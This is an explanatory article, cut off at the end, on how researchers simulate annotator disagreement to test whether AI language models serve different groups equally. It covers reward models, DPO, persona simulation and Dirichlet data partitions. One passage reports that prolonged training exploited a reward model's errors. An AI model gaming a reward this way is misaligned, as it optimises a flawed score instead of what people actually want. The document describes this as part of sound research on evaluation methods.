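# Simulated annotator disagreement in tests of whether AI alignment holds across groups of people

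## How models learn from people who disagree

Simulated annotator disagreement is a method for testing whether an AI language model serves different groups of people equally well. A language model is a program that produces text. Developers shape its behavior with judgments from annotators, who are people, or programs imitating people, that compare or rate its outputs. These judgments often conflict. To test how a model treats each side, a developer needs judgments from many people in every group, which are expensive to collect. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) puts the cost of a smaller contract with a data vendor at about $500,000. Many researchers therefore simulate the disagreement, either by using programs as annotators or by dividing one existing dataset among imaginary users. How far to trust the results depends partly on what a model learns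 from people's choices.

### From a choice to a score

Preference data consists of records, each containing a prompt, two responses to it, and an annotator's choice between them. The chosen response only has to be better than the other one. Annotators often answer on a graded scale, from "A is much better" to "B is much better", but developers commonly reduce the grade to a win or loss before training. The standard record also doesn't identify the annotator. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) represents it as a prompt, a preferred response and a dispreferred one. If two annotators choose opposite responses, the dataset gains two contradictory records, with nothing to show that they came from different people.

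To turn choices into numbers, developers use the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for pairwise contests. It gives each response a score, r, and predicts the choice from the difference:

P(first preferred) = sigmoid(r1 − r2), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Equal scores give each response a 50% chance. A lead of 1 gives the first response a 73% chance, and a lead of 3 gives it a 95% chance. Adding the same constant to both scores doesn't change these chances.

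The scores come from a reward model, usually a language model whose final layer outputs a single number instead of a next word. Developers fit it on many records by minimizing −log sigmoid(r_chosen − r_rejected). The loss is about 0.13 when the model scores the chosen response 2 points above the rejected one, and about 2.13 when it scores it 2 points below. Training adjusts the model to make such mistakes rarer. Most developers make only one pass through the data, because further passes lead the model to memorize it.

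Suppose that ten annotators compare the same two responses and seven choose A. The loss over those ten records is lowest when the predicted chance of A is exactly 70%, which means that A's score leads the other response's by log(7/3), or about 0.85. The lead would be the same if all ten people were torn and each picked A seven times in ten. The scores therefore reflect the size of the majority, but not whether the annotators held firm opposing views or were all undecided. Many developers also discard the size of the majority by taking a majority vote before training, which treats a seven-to-three split as unanimous.

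Annotators often disagree about which of two responses is better. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) examined the individual judgments in two datasets: MultiPref, with 10,000 pairs of responses and four annotators for each, and HelpSteer2, with 12,000 pairs and three to five annotators for each. They counted a pair as diverging when annotators disagreed about which response was better, and left out pairs on which everyone saw a tie or only a slight difference. By that count, 39% of MultiPref and 24% of HelpSteer2 diverged. The original release of HelpSteer2 had excluded the examples with high disagreement. Most of the disagreement arose because annotators wanted different lengths, formats or levels of difficulty, or read a vague prompt in different ways, and had little to do with mistakes.

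Reward models mostly failed to reflect this disagreement. Zhang and colleagues trained one to predict HelpSteer2's five-point helpfulness ratings, averaged or otherwise combined across annotators. Its scores for the two responses differed by 1.57 points where annotators agreed on a winner and by 0.86 where most of them saw a tie. Where annotators strongly preferred opposite responses, the gap was 1.34, much closer to the gap for agreement than to the gap for a tie. Training on every individual label instead of combined ratings did not solve the problem.

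### From a score to behavior

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses the reward model to change the language model itself. The classic recipe is the one with which Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, built InstructGPT at OpenAI. They hired about 40 contractors, who first wrote example answers for the model to imitate. The contractors then ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt, which yields 6 to 36 pairs per prompt, and the researchers fitted a reward model to those pairs. In the last stage the language model wrote responses, the reward model scored them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm made high-scoring text more likely. Training at this stage aims to maximize

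average reward − β × (distance from the starting model)

where β sets the price of drifting. Without that price, the model could wander into odd text on which the reward model's scores mean little.

RLHF is now one of several training stages. Developers also train models on example answers and on tasks with checkable solutions, such as mathematics. Human choices still matter for the parts of an answer that nobody can check automatically, and Lambert reports that the leading laboratories continue to treat human preference data as a competitive advantage.

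Direct preference optimization (DPO) reaches the same objective without a separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues began with the penalized objective above and worked out what the reward must be if a given model is the best possible one. Call a response's gain the logarithm of its probability under the trained model divided by its probability under the starting model. The reward then equals β times the gain, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Since Bradley-Terry uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, the extra term cancels, and what remains is a loss that a developer can compute directly from the records:

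loss = −log sigmoid(β × (gain of chosen − gain of rejected))

Each DPO update makes the chosen response more likely and the rejected one less likely, and the update is larger when the model ranks the two in the wrong order. In tests on models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO did as well as or better than RLHF at controlling sentiment, summarizing and holding a dialogue.

Both methods can train a model to almost never write the response a minority prefers. In the earlier example, seven annotators chose A and three chose B. If the starting model wrote A and B equally often and training fits that vote exactly, the finished model writes A (7/3)^(1/β) times as often as B. With β at 0.1, that is about 4,800 times as often. Real training rarely fits a single pair so exactly, because most pairs have only a few judgments and the model has to generalize from others. But whenever β is below 1, the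 objective favors a larger majority in the outputs than there was among the annotators.

It therefore matters who the annotators are. Ouyang and colleagues' contractors agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, and the paper describes the result as alignment to the preferences of "a specific group of people", mostly its labelers and researchers. To test whether those preferences carry over to others, the team split the labelers into five groups, trained reward models on four groups at a time, and predicted the choices of the fifth. Accuracy fell only from 72.4% on the training groups to 69.6% on the held-out group. That is mildly reassuring about labelers from one hiring pool working on prompts that were over 96% English, but it is weak evidence about anyone else.

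### When the choice is whether to refuse

Safety fine-tuning applies the same methods to prompts where a helpful answer might do harm. Annotators have to weigh harm against usefulness, and the better response may be a refusal, a warning or a partial answer. Even a single research team may weigh the two differently at different stages. Ouyang and colleagues, for example, prioritized helpfulness during training, then asked labelers to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation.

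Reasonable people can disagree about which of two responses is better without misreading either one. In one example from MultiPref, a user asks which concepts to build into a video game whose objective is to overthrow the US government. One response declines, and the other calls the question fascinating and starts to discuss politics, sociology and psychology. An annotator who thinks of the many games and novels with such a plot will find the refusal silly, while one who worries that the request is a disguised attempt to get practical advice may prefer it.

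Zhang and colleagues found this conflict between complying and refusing in about 5% of the diverging MultiPref examples they classified and 4% of those from HelpSteer2. Conflicts over how to refuse were more common in MultiPref, at 20%. These shares are modest, but a wrong guess here is worse for a user than an overlong answer. A majority vote also imposes one choice on everyone, including people who would have chosen the other.

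### Federated learning and its imaginary users

Federated learning trains a shared model on data that stays with its owners, called clients, instead of being collected in one place. Clients may be phone users, hospitals or whole communities. *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (McMahan, Moore and colleagues, 2016), a paper from Google, introduced the method along with an algorithm called federated averaging, or FedAvg. In each round of FedAvg, a server picks some clients at random and sends them the current model. Each client trains its copy on its own data for one or more passes, then sends back the altered model but not the data. The server averages the copies, weighting each by its client's number of examples, and the next round starts from the average. If three clients hold 600, 300 and 100 examples, their weights are 60%, 30% and 10%, so a group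 with little data has little influence on the shared model.

This arrangement suits studies of many different users because every user already has a separate dataset, and the datasets are assumed to differ. But the real data is private, and most researchers have none, so they divide a public dataset among simulated clients. McMahan and colleagues sorted images of handwritten digits by digit and gave each of 100 clients two blocks of the sorted images, so that most clients had only two digits. Later researchers often use random draws from a Dirichlet distribution to set the uneven shares.

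The same paper also divided text by who produced it. One division treated each speaking role in Shakespeare's plays as a client, for a total of 1,146 clients, and another grouped 10 million social media posts by author. With a tenth of the clients taking part in each round, and the best of the local training settings compared, a digit model needed 18 rounds to reach its target accuracy on shuffled data and 173 on the sorted blocks. The Shakespeare model needed 192 rounds on shuffled, evenly sized data and 41 when each client was a role. McMahan and colleagues suspected that a few roles with many lines made local training more valuable. The tasks and models differed too, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of an artificial division, but it does give a reason not to assume that a harsh artificial division behaves like a natural one.

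### Three ways in which two groups can differ

Researchers describe differences between clients with three probability distributions, in which x is the thing that somebody judges and y is the verdict. When teachers at two schools mark essays, for example, x is an essay and y is the mark a teacher gives it.

P(x) is how often each kind of input comes up. It differs between two schools if one's pupils write mostly about history and the other's mostly about poetry. With language models, it differs when two groups send different prompts, which is called input skew.

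P(y) is how often each verdict comes up, regardless of the essay. It differs if the first school passes nine essays in ten and the second passes six in ten. This difference is called label skew, and it can arise even if the teachers would agree on every essay, since one school may have stronger pupils.

P(y|x), read as "the probability of y given x", is how often a given item x receives each verdict y. It differs between the two schools if most teachers at one would pass an essay that most teachers at the other would fail. Groups that differ in this way have conflicting preferences. The disagreement over the video game is an example, where x is the prompt with its two responses and y is the annotator's choice.

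Papers on federated learning call this last case concept shift or label preference skew. Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Federated Learning on Non-IID Data*, give the example of a cat picture that one user marks "like" and another marks "dislike". They list it separately from label distribution skew, which they say is what researchers usually mean by uneven client data when they give no further detail. Ben Ali, El-Rifai and colleagues (2024), in *Comparative Evaluation of Clustered Federated Learning Methods*, warn that several kinds of difference can occur together. They reviewed papers on methods that sort clients into similar groups and found that most never clearly define which kind they address. A claim that a method handles "heterogeneous users" may therefore not show whether those users disagreed.

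Researchers have taken three positions on where the disagreement in a test should come from. Some favor simulating annotators with programs that judge the same outputs as different people might. Others would keep an existing dataset's labels but divide them unevenly among imaginary users, so that each has a different mix. A third group would use only recorded judgments from real people and form the groups based on those people's own choices.

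## The case for simulated annotators

Human annotators judge only the responses they see. When a developer retrains a language model, the new version writes responses that nobody has judged. The developer can try to bring back the same annotators, or recruit others and accept that the score may change because the annotators are different. Simulated annotators can judge the new responses within hours and judge the old ones again for comparison. *PERSONA* (Castricato, Lile and colleagues, 2025) gives this as a main reason for simulating annotators. It praises PRISM, a dataset in which people from many countries rated language models' answers to questions that were often divisive, but points out that a researcher with a new model cannot test it on the same respondents.

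A researcher can also know some simulated annotators' preferences exactly. When a person picks response A over response B, the choice may reflect a strong preference, a slight one or a mistake. If a program chooses by a scoring rule, the researcher can look up its score for any response and calculate how much lower B scores than A. The argument is weaker for a language model playing a part, because the researcher knows the description of the person but not the preferences the model will derive from it.

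Small groups stand to gain the most from simulated annotators. If one person in 200 has a certain combination of age, religion and occupation, a random sample of 1,000 people will include about five of them, too few to show how well a model serves the group. A simulator can produce a thousand imaginary members. *DeepPersona* (2025), which introduces a generator of detailed imaginary profiles, argues that researchers can build specialized cohorts and stress-test alignment without sensitive user data.

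The program has these advantages even if it does not judge as people would. It is therefore convenient for comparing training methods, but its results may not show how real groups fare.

### Faulty teachers and a noisy crowd

Earlier simulated annotators judged the movements of simulated robots. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *B-Pref*, built a benchmark for methods that train a robot from comparisons: a teacher watches two short clips of its behavior and picks the better one. Other researchers had often used a perfect teacher, a program that always picked the clip with the higher true reward. Real people make mistakes, so Lee and colleagues wrote teachers that err in set ways. Their starting point was the Bradley-Terry formula with one extra dial:

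P(first clip preferred) = sigmoid(β × (R1 − R2))

R1 and R2 are the total true rewards of the two clips, and β sets how reliably the teacher follows them. (This β is unrelated to the one that sets the penalty for drifting in RLHF.) When β is zero, the teacher chooses at random, and as β grows, it gets closer to always choosing the clip with the higher total. One of the flawed teachers uses a β of 1. Another reverses its choice 10% of the time. A third skips the question if neither clip shows much of the desired behavior, and a fourth declares a tie when the totals are close. The last is short-sighted and gives less weight to earlier moments, so that one ten steps before the end of a clip counts about 35% as much as the final one. Lee and colleagues introduced one flaw at a time to measure each one's effect separately.

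Two leading training methods generally did well with the perfect teacher and with teachers that skipped questions or declared ties, but they often did badly when the teacher could give wrong answers. Lee and colleagues could measure the damage because they had written the true reward themselves. They divided the reward a robot earned after learning from a teacher by the reward it earned after training directly on the true reward. Nobody can calculate that ratio for a human teacher. However, all the teachers in the benchmark are designed to favor the same robot behavior, and they differ in how well their answers reflect it.

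In *AlpacaFarm*, Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) applied the idea to language models. They created 13 simulated annotators by prompting several commercial models with varied formats and examples. For training, they also reversed 25% of the pool's choices at random. A thousand judgments cost $6, about a fiftieth of what crowdworkers charged. Before the random reversals, the pool agreed with the majority vote of three human annotators 65% of the time, compared with 66% for a fourth human annotator.

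A single GPT-4 prompt could agree with people at least as often as the whole noisy pool did, but it was a worse guide to how training would go. When Dubois and colleagues trained models on human choices, the models improved for a while and then got worse, as further training exploited the reward model's errors. The noisy pool reproduced this decline. The single GPT-4 annotator did not, and a researcher relying on it would have concluded that training could safely continue for much longer. Dubois and colleagues suspected that this was because the single annotator was too consistent. Its individual judgments differed from its own majority vote about 10% of the time, compared with 35% for people and 43% for the noisy pool.

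Their main result is the best evidence for using simulation to compare methods. They ranked a set of models by how often annotators preferred each model's responses to those of a reference model, once using simulated annotators for both training and judging and once using humans for both. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.98, or 0.94 when limited to models the team had trained itself. A simulator that disagreed with the human majority on a third of questions could therefore still identify the better training method.

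That result doesn't extend easily to groups with different preferences. Dubois and colleagues hired only crowdworkers who agreed with the research team on more than 70% of a set of test questions, which removed some human disagreement before the comparison. The random reversals also don't reflect a different viewpoint. The team explains that the pools with and without reversals represent the same underlying preferences. A method that does well in this test can cope with inconsistent labels, but it may still train a model that ignores a minority with a firm view.

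The noisy pool was more realistic and better for choosing a method, but it was a worse source of training data than the consistent GPT-4 annotator for a model that people would use. When people judged the results, the model trained on the noisy pool won 43% of its comparisons, slightly less than the 44% it had won before that training. A model trained on the GPT-4 annotator won 50%, and one trained on human choices won 55%.

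### Personas played by a language model

Persona prompting uses descriptions of people, instead of random variation, to produce disagreement. A researcher gives a language model a profile, such as that of a retired teacher in a small town, and tells it to judge as that person would. Castricato and colleagues used this method to build a test of pluralistic alignment, the goal of making language models serve people with different values.

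They started with microdata from the US Census Bureau, which contains individual respondents' answers instead of totals for whole areas. This makes a sampled profile unlikely to combine implausible traits, such as being a child and earning a large salary. They then added scores for five personality traits, using published probabilities, and drew core values, quirks and mannerisms from lists they had compiled by hand. GPT-4 filled in open-ended details such as lifestyle and rejected about 8.5% of the profiles as inconsistent. This left 1,586 personas, described by up to 33 attributes. One is a 73-year-old retired manager, born in the Philippines, who votes Democrat, gardens and gestures while speaking. Another is a 10-year-old girl, an odd choice to judge answers on divisive political topics because her political views are listed as "Too young to have political views".

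The team filtered PRISM down to 3,868 prompts by removing short ones, ones without a question mark and ones that GPT-4 did not consider controversial. They then assigned the prompts to personas at random. In real data, some topics come up mostly in one group, and a model might learn to link the topic to that group's opinions. Random assignment removes this skew, so any difference between personas has to come from their preferences.

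To produce each pair of responses, GPT-4 first answered the prompt without seeing the persona, which gave an answer for a supposedly typical user. It then received the persona's profile, criticized its own answer from that persona's point of view and rewrote it. The dataset records the rewrite as the preferred response. Each persona has 200 such pairs, half for training and half for testing, for a total of 317,200 pairs.

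The recorded preference is an assumption. To check it, Castricato and colleagues had GPT-4 play the personas and choose between the two responses, and it picked the rewrite 96% of the time. This shows that GPT-4 can usually recognize a response it has adapted to a profile, but it's weak evidence about anybody's preferences, since GPT-4 also wrote both responses.

Some of that agreement also has a simpler explanation. In the rewriting step, the researchers told GPT-4 that the person prefers short answers and will hate long ones, whatever the persona, and required a rewrite shorter than the original. The personas' shared preference for brevity therefore came from the prompt rather than the census, and a reward model trained on these pairs could pick many of the winners by choosing the shorter response, without learning anything about how the retired manager differs from the child.

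Because GPT-4 wrote each preferred response for one persona, two personas rarely, if ever, have a recorded choice on the same pair. Conflicting preferences appear only when a researcher has the evaluator judge the same pair in the roles of different personas. Castricato and colleagues did something similar to examine which attributes matter. They added a fourth attribute to personas that had three, measured how much the evaluator's choices changed, and found that no single attribute dominated.

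To score a new language model, a researcher has it answer the prompts and then asks an evaluator with access to the persona whether each answer needs revision. Models given no information about the persona passed only about 5% of the time. Models did best when they were shown the profile and summarized the relevant parts before answering. The main attraction of the design is that anyone can run the same test on a later model with the same personas. However, the population stays the same only as long as the model that simulates it does, and a company may change or withdraw its commercial model.

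#### What the human check measured

Castricato and colleagues also compared language models with people. They hired 80 participants through Prolific, a website for recruiting research subjects, and assigned four to each of 20 personas. Each participant answered 10 questions by choosing the response that their persona would prefer. For each persona, the researchers compared the model's answer with the majority answer of three participants and kept the fourth in reserve.

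They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the matches that two annotators would produce by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two annotators agree on 85% of questions and would agree on 50% by chance, kappa is 0.35 / 0.5, or 0.7. GPT-4's kappa scores mostly fell between 0.6 and 0.8, which researchers usually call substantial agreement. Llama 3 70B and Mistral Large, two models with downloadable weights, agreed with the participants more closely than GPT-4 did.

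But the participants were imitating the personas too. They were told to set aside their own preferences and answer as the persona would, and the procedure didn't match them to personas with similar traits. If the persona is a rural veteran, and both GPT-4 and the participants assume he would want a blunt answer about gun laws, they'll agree and kappa will be high, although nobody has asked a rural veteran. If the assumption is a stereotype, the agreement shows only that the model and the participants share it.

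The check does rule out some failures, since GPT-4 evidently used the profiles and drew inferences from them that ordinary people would also draw. It doesn't show whether those inferences hold for people who have the traits, which researchers have tested by comparing persona prompting with the judgments of real groups. Castricato and colleagues acknowledge that their data may not fully reflect human preferences and that models may be worse at playing people from underrepresented or marginalized groups. If they are, persona prompting is least reliable for the people whose numbers researchers would most want to increase.

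### Users built from reward models

In *PersonalLLM*, Zollo, Siah and colleagues (2025) defined each simulated user by a formula. They wanted many users with different tastes but considered it reductive to derive those tastes from race, gender or other demographic labels. They also wanted to avoid using GPT-4 as the evaluator, because it is expensive and its behavior can change over time.

They collected 10,402 open-ended prompts and had eight strong language models answer each one. Most preference datasets pair a good response with a visibly worse one, so most people would agree on the winner. Eight good responses leave more room for taste. Ten existing reward models then scored every response. The score that a simulated user gives to a response is a weighted sum:

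user's score = w1 × (score from reward model 1) + … + w10 × (score from reward model 10)

The weights are positive and add up to 1. They differ from user to user but stay the same across prompts, so each user has a consistent taste.

Two imaginary users can disagree because they weight the same two reward models differently. Suppose that the first model favors detailed answers and the second favors brief ones. If Ana's weights are 0.8 and 0.2 and Ben's are 0.2 and 0.8, Ana will tend to prefer the more detailed answer and Ben the briefer one.

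| | Reward model 1 | Reward model 2 | Ana's score | Ben's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response A | 3 | 1 | 0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × 1 = 2.6 | 0.2 × 3 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.4 |
| Response B | 1 | 2 | 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 2 = 1.2 | 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 2 = 1.8 |

Ana prefers A and Ben prefers B. They saw the same two responses and neither made a mistake, so the disagreement comes from conflicting preferences. With these scores, anyone who puts more than a third of the weight on the first reward model will prefer A, as Ana does. A researcher can also compare their losses. Ben loses 0.4 points if a language model always writes A, and Ana loses 1.4 if it always writes B. If the researcher had only two human votes, one for each response, the disagreement would look like an even split.

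To create a large population, Zollo and colleagues drew the weights at random from a Dirichlet distribution, which generates sets of positive numbers that add up to 1. Its parameter, alpha, sets how uneven the numbers are. A high alpha gives every user nearly equal weights, so their tastes are similar, while a low alpha gives each user one dominant reward model. In federated learning, the same distribution sets how much of each label a client holds, whereas here it changes a user's verdict on a particular response.

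Most of the experiments used an alpha of 0.05. With ten reward models, a user's largest weight is at least 0.7 on average. A population of 1,000 users drawn this way is closer to ten groups with some variation within each than to 1,000 people with unrelated tastes.

Zollo and colleagues compared the resulting disagreement with that from persona prompting. For the baseline, they prompted one of their reward models with 1,000 personas from PersonaHub, a large collection of synthetic profiles. Each simulated user or persona picked a favorite among the eight responses to each prompt. The most popular response won a majority of the weighted users on about half of the prompts, compared with nearly 90% for the personas. At least five of the eight responses were somebody's favorite on roughly 60% of prompts for the weighted users, compared with about 30% for the personas.

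This is an advantage for a researcher who needs a difficult test, but the comparison has limits. A reward model is built to score responses and may be poor at acting out a profile, so the result may not apply to stronger language models that do this better. The amount of disagreement among the weighted users also depends on alpha, which the researchers chose. Greater diversity is useful only up to the amount found among the people being simulated, and this comparison included no people.

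Other checks suggest the disagreement is at least not random. The simulated users split more often on prompts with words such as "imagine", "opinion" and "poem" than on prompts that began with "who", "when" or "where", which usually have a factual answer. A shared preference for length or bullet points did not explain their choices. Even so, the source of the disagreement is unclear. Two reward models may differ because their developers trained them on different people's choices, or because the developers used different base models and training settings. In the latter case, a weighted user's preferences might not match any real person's.

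The team also compared its simulated population's answers to survey questions with those of large samples of Americans. The score was 1 minus the distance between the two distributions of answers, so a perfect match would score 1. The simulated population scored 0.839 against the US population as a whole, and it scored higher than the older language models tested for 59 of 60 demographic groups.

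However, the same simulated population matched different groups almost equally well. It scored 0.833 against Black respondents and 0.832 against white respondents, and its scores for the lowest and highest income groups were also within 0.01 of each other. A population with varied answers can be moderately close to every group without reproducing the differences between them. Ada, an early and much weaker OpenAI model, scored almost as high for the same two racial groups (0.823 and 0.817). The survey check therefore provides little evidence about whether any particular set of simulated users resembles a particular group.

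Zollo and colleagues write that they "do not claim" that their simulated users give a high-fidelity picture of human behavior. They defend the simulation by comparing it to ImageNet, a collection of labeled photographs that researchers used for years to test image recognition. They argue that telling apart 120 breeds of dog is not a realistic task for most applications, but methods that did better on ImageNet also did better elsewhere. A difficult simulation could likewise help researchers find methods that later work with people.

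Zollo and colleagues simulated 10,000 past users, each with judgments on 50 prompts, and tested whether a language model could serve a new user better by borrowing examples from similar past users. Borrowing examples helped slightly. The same experiment with people would have required half a million comparisons before the researchers knew whether the idea was worth pursuing. But the ImageNet analogy depends on methods keeping their advantage outside the simulation. AlpacaFarm provided evidence that they do for a single set of shared preferences, but Zollo and colleagues did not test this for their simulated users, whose preferences conflict.

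### Imperfect but diverse populations

Some researchers accept that individual simulated users will be wrong and aim only for a plausible population. *After Talking with 1,000 Personas* (2026), a study that trains assistants to offer help before users ask, takes this approach. It compares the demographics of its 1,000 personas with those of the larger collection they came from, and their daily schedules with a national survey of how Americans spend their time. The schedules contained too much work. Many studies do not define the population they want to simulate. *Whose Personae?* (2025), a review of 63 studies that used synthetic personas, calls persona datasets a valuable resource but reports that 43% of the studies targeted an undifferentiated "general population" and only 35% explicitly discussed whether their personas were representative.

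The largest recent project is MatrAIx, which Li, Hao and colleagues (2026) present as a way to test AI systems and other digital products on varied users. It contains 8.3 billion persona records, about as many as there are people, and the team has released roughly one million of them. Each record describes a person along as many as 1,290 dimensions, from age and language to hobbies and attitudes to risk. For a test, researchers select a suitable group of records and pair each one with a language model, which fills in a survey, talks to a chatbot, browses a website or operates an app as that persona. This simulated user can react to a system over several steps, unlike an annotator who compares two finished responses.

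About 600,000 of the released records draw on information about real people, including survey answers, product reviews and biographies. More than half of those come from Wikipedia, so they describe people notable enough to have an article. The other 400,000 are synthetic. A program generates each one by filling in the dimensions in sequence, drawing each value from probabilities that depend on earlier values. For instance, primary language and region affect the probabilities for English proficiency, and a rule excludes any person whose primary language is English but who cannot speak it.

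This helps only partly with rare groups. Li and colleagues chose the synthetic records so that the release as a whole would approximate published figures for age, region, gender and urban or rural residence. They do not claim to match every combination of the 1,290 dimensions, and no existing dataset would let them. A researcher can get 1,000 records of elderly rural programmers who distrust technology, but the other traits in those records will partly reflect the generator's assumptions.

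Li and colleagues argue that simulated users don't have to model human behavior perfectly to be useful, because a diverse population of them can still expose unusual cases, problems for particular groups and other failures before a product reaches real users. One of their tests, in which simulated users browsed Apple's News app and decided whether to subscribe, makes this plausible. One simulated user declined because the catalog had almost nothing on agronomy and no coverage in Spanish, the persona's primary language. A developer can check that complaint by opening the catalog, and it may be useful even if no real user resembles the persona.

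The argument for simulated annotators works for finding failures because a person can verify each one afterwards. It is much weaker for showing that a system has no failures or that it serves one group as well as another. The simulation would then have to include the people who might have trouble and reproduce their reactions in roughly the right proportions.

The project's own results show how uncertain those proportions are. Li and colleagues ran 18,189 trials on eight tasks with three language models playing the personas: Claude Opus 4.8, GPT 5.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5. In one task, the personas read a page of subscription plans for the software product Notion and chose one. Although the personas and the page were the same for each model, the share that picked a paid plan was 23.2% with Opus, 75.8% with GPT and 93.9% with Haiku. Across 88 questions comparable between models, the median kappa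 was about zero, so two models playing the same persona typically agreed no more often than by chance.

Some patterns held across models. When the researchers asked whether personas would keep using a financial chatbot, all three models put four groups with different levels of trust in the same order. Li and colleagues found that effects were clearest when a trait was directly relevant to the task. But when they tested reactions to a higher price for a board game, they found no reliable difference between personas who cared about cost and those who preferred premium products, even with 1,000 personas per model.

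They also tested whether the models followed their profiles. For ten traits, mostly stylistic ones such as humor, politeness and emoji use, they gave some personas the trait and others its opposite. Opus followed the profile in 366 of 400 trials (91.5%), and a newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so in 79.2%. Opus judged the responses of both models, without human labels.

The models failed in consistent ways. Opus stayed polite in all five app trials that called for impoliteness, and GPT-5.6 Sol didn't produce a long-winded persona in any of the four settings. Li and colleagues attribute such cases to the models' training, which favors polite and polished text. For a test of alignment across groups, this is worse than random error because it makes the simulated population more uniform, always in the same direction. Even when a model can write in a given style, that doesn't show it can predict what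 people with that style prefer.

Li and colleagues recommend treating the results as hypotheses to test on people, and repeating important studies with more than one model. They warn in particular about using the same model to play the users and to run the product. A favorable score could then mean that the product served its users well, or that the model gave higher scores to output like its own. Their experiments could not separate these explanations, so they advise rerunning the same personas with at least one model unrelated to the product.

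## Dividing one dataset unevenly to stand for different users

Researchers can simulate different users by dividing an existing dataset unevenly among them. The dataset already contains judgments, so the researchers don't have to predict what anyone would choose. One simulated user might receive mostly questions about cooking and another mostly questions about law. The researchers then train a shared model across these users, usually by federated learning, and measure how much the uneven split worsens the model's performance.

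The method costs very little because it needs no new annotators or paid access to a commercial model. It is also exactly repeatable, since a computer's random draws follow from a starting number called a seed, and anyone with the same data, code and seed gets the same simulated users. This repeatability isn't guaranteed when a commercial model plays the personas.

A partition also lets the researcher keep the records, the model and the amount of training fixed and change only how the records are divided. If a training method works on an even division and repeatedly fails on uneven ones, the unevenness is the likely cause. Real clients differ in topic, amount of data and label quality at once, which makes the cause of a failure harder to find.

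Uneven data causes trouble when the server averages the clients' copies of the model. Jiang and Sarkar (2026), in *Personalized Federated Direct Preference Optimization via LoRA Adapters*, use a standard measure of how far the clients pull apart. It relies on gradients. A client's gradient is the direction in which a small change to the model would alter its loss fastest, together with how steep that change is. The measure is

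gradient diversity = average over clients of (distance between the client's gradient and the average gradient)²

The diversity is zero if all clients would change the model in the same way. If they would change it in opposite ways, averaging cancels much of what each has learned. In the theory that Jiang and Sarkar build on, diversity adds an error that more rounds of training can remove only if the training steps also shrink.

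By adjusting the unevenness, a researcher can look for the point at which it becomes a problem. *Federated Visual Classification with Real-World Data Distribution*, a 2020 paper on image recognition, plots accuracy against a continuous range of unevenness. When the clients' data were nearly identical, accuracy came close to that of a model trained on all the data in one place.

These advantages have made random uneven partitions routine. *Trustworthy Distributed Machine Learning in Cloud-Edge-IoT Systems* (2026), a survey, counts the Dirichlet partition among the most widely used ways to simulate uneven client data. *Federated Learning on Non-IID Data Silos* (2021) calls the Dirichlet distribution "an appropriate choice to simulate real-world data distribution" and notes that it is commonly used in Bayesian statistics. ("Non-IID" means not independent and identically distributed, so here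 clients hold different mixtures of data.) Its common use in Bayesian statistics shows that the distribution is convenient, but is not evidence that real users' data follow it.

### The Dirichlet procedure

PersonalLLM used a Dirichlet distribution to weight its reward models. In a partition, the numbers drawn are the clients' shares of a class of records. The usual procedure has three steps:

1. Sort the records into classes, such as the digit in an image or the topic of a question.
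2. For each class, draw one share per client from Dirichlet(alpha).
3. Give each client its share of that class, chosen at random from the records in it.

*Heterogeneity-Guided Client Sampling* (2023) gives a formula for the third step. If a class has N records and a client drew the share s, the client receives s × N of them. Each class has its own draw, so a client with a large share of one class may have almost none of another.

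Suppose a dataset contains 1,000 records where the annotator preferred a refusal and 1,000 where they preferred an answer that complied with the request. The table shows invented but typical draws for three clients.

| | Client 1 | Client 2 | Client 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Alpha = 0.1** | | | |
| Shares of "refusal preferred" | 0.94 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Shares of "compliance preferred" | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.88 |
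| Records held | 1,040 | 70 | 890 |
| Proportion preferring refusal | 90% | 71% | 1% |
| **Alpha = 100** | | | |
| Shares of "refusal preferred" | 0.35 | 0.32 | 0.33 |
| Shares of "compliance preferred" | 0.31 | 0.35 | 0.34 |
| Records held | 660 | 670 | 670 |
| Proportion preferring refusal | 53% | 48% | 49% |

With the large alpha, the three clients are almost interchangeable. With the small alpha, client 1 looks like a cautious user and client 3 like a permissive one. But no annotator's judgment has changed, and the division alone doesn't show that the two users would disagree about any request. The small alpha also leaves client 2 with only 70 records, so if a method performs poorly for this client, the cause may be the lack of data rather than the mixture.

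The 2020 image study also measures the unevenness with one number. Each client's score is the sum of the absolute differences between its class proportions and those of the whole dataset, and the overall score is the average across clients, weighted by their number of records. In the example, the overall score is 0.87 for the small alpha and 0.04 for the large one. With two equally common classes, the highest possible score is 1, which occurs when no client has records from both.

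Researchers need such a measure because the same alpha can mean different things in different papers. *Measuring the Effects of Non-Identical Data Distribution for Federated Visual Classification* (2019) draws a random mixture of classes for each client, instead of randomly dividing each class among the clients. It also multiplies alpha by each class's overall proportion before drawing. With ten equally common classes, its alpha of 1 produces the same mixtures as an alpha of 0.1 in *Rethinking LoRA for Data Heterogeneous Federated Learning* (2026), which does not rescale alpha. The 2026 paper treats an alpha of 0.5 as severely uneven, while the experiments in *Heterogeneity-Guided Client Sampling* use values as low as 0.001.

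A simpler procedure is to give each client examples from only a fixed number of classes, as McMahan and colleagues did in effect with their sorted digits. Another is to divide part of the dataset by class and the rest at random. *Non-IID data in Federated Learning* (2024), a survey of these procedures, reports that Dirichlet partitions produce a range of realistic datasets, but that researchers have not agreed on which conditions a method should be tested under. Two methods described as handling uneven data may therefore have passed very different tests.

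The first step, sorting records into classes, is easy for images of digits but not for text. A preference record has no obvious class, and even the position of the chosen response is usually arbitrary, so researchers have to choose what to divide by. *Rethinking LoRA* divides a collection of mathematics problems by problem type. Studies of alignment have made various choices, and some did not skew the data at all.

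### Random divisions

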